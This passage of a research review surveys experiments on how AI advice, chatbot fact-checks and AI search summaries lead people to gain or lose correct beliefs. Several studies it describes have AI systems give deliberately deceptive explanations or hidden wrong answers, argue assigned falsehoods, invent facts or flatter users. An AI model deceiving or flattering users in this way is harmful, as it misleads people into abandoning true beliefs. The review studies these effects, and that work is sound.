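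*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of helping people check a claim. The researchers recruited 80 people online, 16 for each of five groups, and asked each person to judge 20 claims. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers, and half were true. ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages before answering and was right about 78% of the claims.

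The table gives participants' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation of the claim was right:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. Reading the passages raised it to 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanations. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were 14 percentage points less accurate than people who saw only the claim.

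Nobody answered before seeing the help, so this too is a comparison between groups. People without help were right only about half the time on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so many of the correct answers lost may have been lucky guesses. Participants who agreed with ChatGPT often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic or that the explanation looked convincing.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation supported the claim. Contradictions like this accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people who saw only an explanation judged the claim correctly even though the explanation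 was wrong.

For the last group, the researchers had ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. People had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT sometimes invented facts for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that rank when arguing for the claim, but gave the correct one, fifth, when arguing against it.

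Weighting the two results by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 69% accuracy for two-sided arguments, so they caused more wrong answers than they prevented. On these figures, a single explanation does better than two-sided arguments when the model is right on more than 60% of claims, and better than the passages when it is right on more than about 70%. More accurate models would widen both advantages if people reacted the same way. These thresholds are rough because each group had 16 people.

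Showing people the passages along with the explanation raised their accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both took slightly longer than reading the passages alone.

### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

Unlike the two experiments above, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people believed before they saw the AI's answer. The 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half also saw an explanation.

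The researchers deliberately made about half of the verdicts wrong. To produce the explanations, they had GPT-3, a 2020 model, complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", then picked the more relevant results. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

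Wrong verdicts alone made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less, and explanations strengthened both effects. The regression coefficients for the verdict alone were 0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones, and explanations added 0.32 and −0.72. Everyone received some verdict, so the coefficients probably measure the difference in belief after a wrong verdict rather than a right one. They are not simple before-and-after changes on the five-point scale, and the regression's interaction terms make the figures for true headlines especially hard to interpret.

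The researchers also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, and concluded that the deceptive ones were more persuasive. But the difference may simply reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, and down three after a deceptive one. People who start out mostly right will tend to move further when the AI is wrong, even if both kinds of explanation are equally convincing.

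People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. For false headlines, explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict. The result for true headlines was unclear, so the experiment doesn't show whether faulty logic matters there too.

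An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), also included trivia, and one sample item shows how hard such material is to prepare. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The "deceptive" explanation, that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, is correct. If the experiment used the item as printed, participants who accepted this explanation were counted as misled for getting the answer right. One bad item would hardly change the averages, and the 2025 results concern headlines only.

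### A count of harmful reversals

Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, makes it possible to count how many correct judgments people gave up. Seventy participants judged 25 short news items as true or fake, saw advice from an AI model trained to detect fake news, and judged them again. Yao chose the items so that the model was wrong about ten of them, calling five true items fake and five fake items true. For a fifth of the items, each participant saw no advice and answered twice.

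Yao's figures imply that participants started with the right answer in 386 cases where the AI then gave wrong advice, and abandoned it in 160 (41%). They started with the wrong answer in 183 cases where the AI's advice was right, and corrected it in 109 (60%). This gives an RSR of 0.59 and a RAIR of 0.60. The sum of 1.18 suggests that people could to some extent tell right advice from wrong, though the items the AI got wrong may also have differed in other ways.

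When participants answered twice without advice, they abandoned 7 of 260 right answers (about 3%), so second thoughts explain very few of the reversals.

Participants lost correct beliefs about both true and false claims. The AI called fake the true claim that the venom of a blue-ringed octopus can kill 26 adults, and the share of participants who judged it correctly fell from 67% to 44%. The AI also endorsed the false claim that Hurricane Helene was "geoengineered" to expand lithium mining, and accuracy fell from 73% to 53%. Both figures include participants who saw the claim without advice, so the drop among those who received advice was probably larger.

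Overall, correct advice raised accuracy by about 13 points and wrong advice lowered it by 27. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, the AI needed to be right about more than 68% of items to help. It was right about 60%, because Yao deliberately included so many errors.

### Fact-checking bots on social platforms

Users of the social network X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

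On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Wack and Warren cite updated results from 188 posts, on which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%. The bots' low agreement rates are therefore partly due to posts that experts also disagree about. But on 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the post true and the other false, so readers who trusted the wrong bot could have lost a correct belief.

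Grok seems to confirm true claims more readily than the old ChatGPT did. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true.

A Perplexity model also judged a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right whenever the two disagreed, about one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts were on true posts, and about one in six of its "true" verdicts were on false posts. Perplexity makes mistakes too, so these are not Grok's error rates, but they give no sign that Grok errs mostly in one direction. Grok gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of the posts it answered. Of the mixed-verdict posts that Perplexity could resolve, it judged 60% accurate, so Grok may still be failing to confirm a good deal of true content.

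The two kinds of error probably affect different people. Someone who asks whether a post is true usually has some doubt about it, so the main danger is that Grok clears a false post. A "false" verdict on a true post is more likely to harm other readers, who believed the post until they saw Grok's reply. Wack and Warren note that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, which would limit this harm. They also classed about a quarter of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, so not every request expresses doubt.

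A bot that correctly says "true" also provides confirmation that other systems seldom give. X lets users write and rate corrections called Community Notes, but its rules do not allow it to display a note confirming that a post is accurate. Only 11% of verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact are "True" or "Mostly True".

### Where AI fact-checks improved belief

In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from these bots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

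Studies that measured beliefs before and after chatbot advice also found gains in accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found that correct labels from chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised messages from a chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 in a control group without the chatbot.

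The largest gains come from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) also measured belief before and after and had a control group. Among people whose worldview depended less on the theory, belief fell 14.7 points more after these conversations than in the control group. The effect was somewhat smaller among people to whom the theory mattered more, though that difference could be due to chance. The reason people gave most often for changing their minds was the AI's factual arguments.

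These participants began with beliefs that were almost certainly false, so an AI that argued against those beliefs was unlikely to talk them out of something true. The experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs, but they can't show how many correct beliefs the same chatbots would talk people out of when the chatbots are wrong. People may also remain dependent on the AI's accuracy, since Rani et al. (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in misinformation without giving people a lasting ability to spot it themselves.

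## Everyday questions and web search

Long before chatbots existed, people sometimes gave up correct answers after looking things up, so studies of ordinary searching provide a baseline for judging AI answers. Three of the studies below, and part of a fourth, recorded what people believed before they searched. None of the experiments on AI-written search answers did, so their results can be used to compare groups but not to count how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

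### What ordinary searching did

In a 2005 study, one of the four behind the 6% to 11% range, Westbrook and colleagues had 75 doctors and nurses each answer eight clinical questions before and after searching an online library. The participants had 17 years' experience on average and were told to spend no more than ten minutes on a question, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*. After searching, 7% of answers went from right to wrong and 33% went from wrong to right, though the rise in the overall score implies slightly fewer corrections, about 28%. Family doctors got 41% right before searching and nurses 17%, but afterward the groups no longer differed measurably.

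*Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, 2013) cites two related studies by Hersh and colleagues that found similar rates, with 4.5% and 10.5% of answers changing from right to wrong.

McKibbon's 2013 experiment also shows how many answers change without any searching. About 110 primary care physicians answered 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for four of the questions, usually two they had answered correctly and two they had not, without knowing which were which. They then answered all 14 again.

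The best early figures on consumers come from Lau and Coiera's *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (2008). They analysed 928 answers from 211 students to health questions, such as whether a mosquito bite can transmit AIDS. The students' search engine covered only three reputable medical sources.

| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
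| Clinicians, online library (Westbrook) | about 25% | 39–45% |
| Physicians, PubMed (McKibbon) | 18% | 39% |
| Same physicians, questions they didn't search | 6% | 10% |
| Students, reputable health sources (Lau and Coiera) | 8% | 66% |

These rates cannot be converted into RSR because nobody recorded which searches turned up wrong or misleading information. But the third row suggests that McKibbon's physicians would have lost about a third as many right answers even without searching. The students lost only slightly more right answers than physicians who had not searched, so the reputable sources may have misled very few students.

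McKibbon reports that searching raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but half the questions the physicians searched were ones they had first answered wrong. Across all the questions, their first answers were right 62% of the time. At the rates in the table, searching every question would have lost them about 11 right answers per 100 questions and gained them about 15, a net gain of only three or four points. Someone who was already right more than about two-thirds of the time would have done better not to search. Lau and Coiera's data fit this pattern. When students were asked whether a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk, 89% were right before searching and 89% after.

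Searching also made people surer of wrong answers. The students were confident in 55% of their wrong answers before searching and 82% after. About 40% of the students who switched from a right answer to a wrong one were more confident in the wrong one. *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* found that after using Google, trainee emergency doctors gave fewer "unsure" answers but more wrong ones. Some of them probably went from having no answer to having a wrong one, rather than giving up a right one.

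### When search results support a false story

Searching online did more harm than good when people used it to check false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. For each article, the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers counted as the right answer.

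In one experiment, 1,010 people judged a false or misleading article, then searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". This experiment had no group that judged the article twice without searching. But two other experiments randomly assigned people to search or not, and belief in false articles was 5.7 and 10.7 percentage points higher among those asked to search.

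Aslett and colleagues suspected that people were landing in "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to show. In the last experiment, they recorded participants' Google results. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles was higher among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable news sites than among people who had not been asked to search, but it was not higher among those who saw only very reliable news sites. The researchers did not control which results people saw, so this doesn't prove that the results caused the belief.

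Search results depended heavily on wording. People who pasted in the headline or web address of a false article got at least one unreliable result 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time when they also included "engineered", and never when they didn't. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it mostly found sites repeating the story.

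Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 and 15 points in the two experiments with random assignment. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, searching would make people more accurate overall if more than about 44% of the articles they checked were true. Most news is true, but people are usually told to "look it up" when a story seems suspicious, and a smaller share of those stories will be true.

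### One answer in place of a list of links

Someone who searches the web to find out whether Rome is further north than New York might find a map, a table of latitudes, and a forum post that gets it wrong. They have to work out the answer themselves, but they can see that the sources disagree. An AI search tool reads pages like these and writes one answer. If it relies on the forum post, the person gets a direct but wrong answer and may never see the map.

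An AI tool's direct reply saves effort, especially when the answer requires combining facts from several pages. It also removes steps, such as comparing two latitudes, where the reader might have noticed a mistake. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, point out that people also lose clues about reliability, such as who published a result. AI tools may list their sources, but less prominently than a search engine does, and the answer may not match those sources.

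A single AI answer doesn't always narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed a Washington Post experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website. Some saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. The paper reports that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely. But every article came from the Post, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether readers of the open web would see competing sources. It also did not test whether readers reached correct answers.

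### Choosing a car

Spatharioti and colleagues compared the two kinds of search in the spring of 2023 by asking 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences but gave no links.

The researchers chose the last pair because the model tended to get it wrong. The model gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them folded down.

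| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of searches | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right on the four ordinary pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the last pair | 93% | 47% |

The three-point advantage on ordinary pairs could easily be chance, so the model's clear benefit was speed. Even if the advantage is real, the model would have to be right on about 94% of choices to match the search engine's accuracy, because a wrong answer lowered accuracy much more than a right one raised it.

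On the last pair, people's choices depended on the answers they got from the model. Of the 51 people who used it, 30 asked only one question. Of those 30, the 23 who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the seven who got a right answer all chose the right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's question, while the seven tended to rephrase it. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got right answers, probably because they asked for the measurements separately.

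Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same car and measurement again. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), notes that nobody did so even though the reported cargo space was abnormally small for an SUV. Afterwards, users of the model rated its results as no less reliable than search engine users rated theirs, and they enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

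The participants gave no answer before searching, and few people already know the cargo space of a 4Runner. Participants probably lost the correct answer they would have found with a search engine, rather than a correct belief. Because they were randomly assigned, we can estimate a rough minimum for that loss of about 46 people in every 100.

### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make the errors easier to notice. They recruited 120 people to choose between the SUVs in three pairs, using a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that gave a probability for each piece of text it produced. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks.

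On the pair where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. All three groups did well on the other two pairs. The highlighting therefore helped people when the model was wrong without noticeably hurting them when it was right, so it did more than make people trust the model less overall.

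The gain came mainly from people asking follow-up questions. Among those whose first question asked for the whole comparison, only two of 19 asked a useful follow-up question with plain answers, whether the model had been right or wrong. With highlighting, five of 24 did so on a pair the model got right, and 15 of 31 on the pair it tended to get wrong.

The experiment's conditions were nearly ideal for highlighting. The researchers picked a case where the model's errors came with low probabilities, and they gave it the right measurements for every question after the first, so anyone who asked again because of the highlighting would get good information. Even so, more than 40% of the people with highlighting chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, a model can be confidently wrong, and asking again may produce the same error.

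### AI summaries above the results

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches, so people get AI advice whether or not they meant to consult an AI. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that 2.5 billion people see these summaries each month.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. Some pages had a summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. Compared with the control group, both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward their position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also lowered support for related policies and intention to act, while the effects of summaries about benefits on these two measures could be due to chance.

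The summaries affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries that focused on harms. Summaries that stressed benefits had a larger effect on people who knew less about the issue. These results show that the summaries influenced people, but not that they led people into error, because a disputed issue may have no right answer and the researchers did not ask people about their attitudes before the search.

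In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) assigned 261 people to search for the answer to one of three medical questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does), whether antioxidants help with female infertility (they don't), or whether traction helps lower back pain (it doesn't). One group saw only links. Another also saw a summary written by an AI, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly.

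A third group saw the same misleading summary alongside a chatbot that taught people how to check information. It suggested steps such as looking up what other sites say about a source, but would not answer the medical question. People engaged with its advice, yet it did not significantly improve their answers or get them to explore more of the search results. Time spent chatting seems to have replaced time spent looking at the results, and some participants wanted a quicker answer than its questions allowed. (Tools that check a chatbot's claims for the user take a different approach.)

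Bink and colleagues recorded how familiar people were with the topic, but not what they thought the answer was at the start. Someone who ended up believing that traction helps back pain might have believed it all along.

### How often the summaries are wrong

Published error rates for AI search vary widely, mostly because researchers have measured different things. The start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions created by OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Over the same period, the share of right answers that readers could not confirm from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

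In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson disputed the results, objecting that SimpleQA contains errors, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. The last objection matters most here, because an error rate on test questions can't be applied to everyday ones. The test also didn't measure how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary links.

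*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the summaries cited. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims, while 2.7% were incorrect according to the pages. The summaries averaged about 13 claims each, so there was roughly one incorrect claim for every three summaries, though the errors may have clustered in a few. An AI checked the claims, and it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100. The test measures whether summaries match their sources, so it doesn't detect errors that come from the sources themselves.

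A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites its finding that the vast majority of AI Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. A reader may get a true but incomplete answer, which an accuracy score might count as right.

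Error rates are much higher on harder or narrower tasks. The Tow Center at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools cited news articles, and found that they were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely expressed uncertainty (Fortune, 2025). That is a serious fault in a search tool, but it is weak evidence of how accurately the tools answer everyday questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag.

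Suppose the 91% figure did hold for everyday questions, and a user was right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the summary's. On a two-option question, the summary would be right in about 81% of disagreements, so switching to its answer would usually be sensible. The Decoder calculates that Google would still show millions of wrong answers an hour. It is unknown how many of them replace a correct belief, because many people search for things they have no view about.

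### Advisers that carry an organisation's name

A chatbot on an airline's or hospital's website seems to speak for the organisation, which may give people another reason to believe it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies for evidence on whether people notice when such systems invent facts. They count customer service chatbots, medical assistants and tools that answer employees' questions as organisation-backed advisors.

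They separate three things that researchers often treat as one: whether a person suspects an error, whether the person checks, and whether the answer affects the decision. Someone may suspect an error but never check, or check and miss it. Nearly all the studies measured the effect on decisions, and few measured suspicion or checking directly.

Few studies examined organisations' own AI advisers, so most of the evidence comes from other AI systems, and it is unclear whether an organisation's name makes people less careful. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a bank's chatbot still influenced participants even when they knew that the bank had a financial interest, so people may not discount such advice much.

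Organisations often add a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not measurably change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Organisations may also undermine their own warnings by advertising the AI as reliable.

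A warning may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but a customer who already has a direct answer has little reason to look for it.

### Medical decisions by the public

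Poor decisions with a chatbot don't always come from bad advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in 2026, in which 1,298 members of the public had to identify a relevant condition in medical scenarios and decide what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever resources they normally would.

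| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. They could have done worse than the models themselves for several reasons. A user might leave out an important symptom, or might overlook or not believe the right condition when the model lists it among several others. The model might also give a wrong answer that replaces the user's correct one, and only this would be a harmful reversal.

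For identifying conditions, miscommunication and missed corrections are the more likely explanation. Working alone with the full scenario, the models were wrong only about 5% of the time, so errors of that kind can explain little. They may have made more errors in conversation, but many of those would have started because the user left something out.

Choosing the right kind of care is different because the models were wrong 44% of the time even on their own. A user who correctly planned to see a doctor urgently could easily have received advice to wait. The assisted and control groups had similar scores, but these could hide such losses if the chatbots corrected about as many wrong plans. To find out, researchers would need to ask people, before they open the chatbot, what care they plan to seek.

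## What decides whether a person gives way

In the third of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues had 420 students answer 30 questions, then gave each student an AI adviser's view on five of them. The last of the five was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so any change of mind on it was a harmful reversal. The adviser always backed the wrong answer to this question. By the researchers' baseline, about 3% of students would have switched by chance, but 29% switched. The rate ranged from 6% to 67% across eight groups, which differed in the kind of advice, the adviser's record and whether students learned the true answers as they went along.

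### Confidence in the first answer

In the second experiment, 128 students discussed a question they were very unsure about (23% confidence on average), and 89% of them switched to the adviser's answer. In the third experiment, students had the same kind of conversation about the correct answer they were most confident in, and 44% switched. Neither group learned the true answers during the process. Guessing explains part of this gap, because about 38% of the unsure students would have switched by chance. Of those who would otherwise have kept their answer, the adviser persuaded roughly 82% of the unsure students and 42% of the confident ones.

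Jones and colleagues also pooled 677 disagreements between people and AI advisers from all four experiments. Their statistical model gives these estimates:

| Initial confidence | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | RSR + RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 1.17 |

When people were 50% confident in their answer, they gave way about equally often whether the adviser was right or wrong, so they showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. At 90% confidence, they were somewhat better at telling the difference. Confidence helped people keep right answers but did much less to stop them from accepting corrections to wrong ones.

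Few answers had that protection. Students were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and nearly half of those answers were wrong.

Some of the resistance to false claims also came from the AI giving in. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and a model instructed to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models instructed to defend a falsehood conceded in 8% of conversations. When the researchers left out the conversations with concessions, the overall advantage of true claims was no longer quite statistically significant, but the link between that advantage and confidence became stronger.

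### Knowledge of the subject

Knowing a subject protected people less than confidence did. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on that subject correctly and were slightly more confident, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts. In most of the medical experiments, experienced clinicians relied less on AI.

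*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found that students gave modestly more weight to AI advice on less familiar topics. 118 students at Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. For each question, they divided 100% between four options, saw an answer from a GPT-3.5 model, and divided it again. The average weight of advice was 0.37, and it was about 0.06 higher on topics students found uncomfortable than on comfortable ones.

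The students also had to know what the adviser was good at, and often they didn't. They overestimated its accuracy in elementary mathematics and underestimated it in ten other subjects, mostly in the social sciences. The adviser was an early model, and newer models may have different strengths, but anyone who uses one still has to work out where it fails.

### The adviser's record, with and without feedback

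In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that kept getting things wrong lost its influence over students only when somebody told them the true answers.

In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, where they were unsure, 95% gave way to an adviser that had been right on the previous four, 80% to one that had been right on two, and 61% to one that had been wrong every time. The second experiment was the same but without feedback, and the rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

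The third experiment assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random. The table shows how many gave up their most confident right answer:

| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

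"Right" and "wrong" here describe the adviser's record on the earlier questions, since every adviser was wrong on the last one. The results suggest that, without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't make people less likely to follow the adviser. They don't show that people prefer unreliable advisers, because the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

Feedback also had a drawback, because it made students more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Students who had seen proof that the adviser was right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who hadn't seen it. They had good reason to give way, because the researchers had chosen the earlier questions so that each student was confidently wrong about two of them. The feedback showed these students that the adviser had been right every time and that their own confidence was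 a poor guide.

Some students followed an adviser even after watching it fail four times, which is harder to justify. Jones and colleagues note that the 21% rate of giving way in the third experiment is not statistically distinguishable from chance, but the chance rate was only about 3% and the group had roughly 50 people, so the adviser probably still had some influence. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% gave way to it. They had been unsure of their answers, but when an adviser is always wrong, its advice is useful evidence for the opposite answer.

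Students without feedback also noticed some errors. On the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of the true claims that contradicted their answers and 53% of the false ones. They rejected many false claims without becoming more sceptical of the adviser. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Outside an experiment, people often get feedback late or never. Someone who accepts a chatbot's claim that New York is further north than Rome may not find out it is wrong for years, and people may never be able to trace bad career or dietary advice to its source.

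### Conversations, hints and human advisers

Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint. In the third experiment, 42% of students gave up their confident right answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. This makes conversation look harmful, but the first four questions, where the adviser was sometimes right, tell a different story. Among students without feedback, the rates of giving way were:

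| | Right at first, adviser wrong | Wrong at first, adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hint | 32% | 25% |
| Conversation | 48% | 81% |

Conversation raised the rate of harmful reversals by 16 points and the rate of helpful ones by 56. When the advice came as hints, students who were confidently wrong ignored three-quarters of the corrections. True claims had an advantage only when the adviser could argue for them, perhaps because a false position is harder to defend when someone who feels sure questions it.

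For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online and replaced the adviser with another participant in about half of the conversations. The rest of the participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone received feedback. The AI got its way in 83% of all conversations and human advisers in 65%. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates were:

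| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 78% |
| Another participant | 33% | 65% |

The AI caused more harmful reversals than a human adviser did, and also more helpful ones. People seemed better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when the adviser was human, but this difference could be due to chance.

A good record made only the AI more persuasive. On the last question, 90% of people gave way to an AI that had been right four times and 55% to one that had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question. Even when they were arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A correct answer supported by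 false statements gives people little reason to trust the adviser next time.

The experiment compares a capable model with strangers, so it doesn't show that people would rather believe a machine than a human expert. Zhang tested the label on its own by telling some students that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert". The label made no measurable difference to how much weight the students gave the advice.

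Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with successful persuasion. In the AI's opening message, flattery was the only feature that did. But flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the correlation doesn't show that it made the AI more persuasive. GPT-5 also flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 had and was still very persuasive.

### Effort and "cognitive surrender"

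Resisting a fluent argument takes effort, and in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who seek out and enjoy hard thinking gave way slightly less often. The rate was about four percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation on the scale that measures this trait, called *need for cognition*. In their experiment with deceptive explanations of headlines, Danry and colleagues found that reflective thinking gave no measurable protection.

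Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make effort central to their explanation. Psychologists commonly distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They call it "offloading" when a person uses AI as an aid while still thinking, as with a calculator, and "cognitive surrender" when the person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as their own.

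The three experiments had 1,372 participants in all, including a small online replication. Everyone answered seven puzzles from a test in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

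In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

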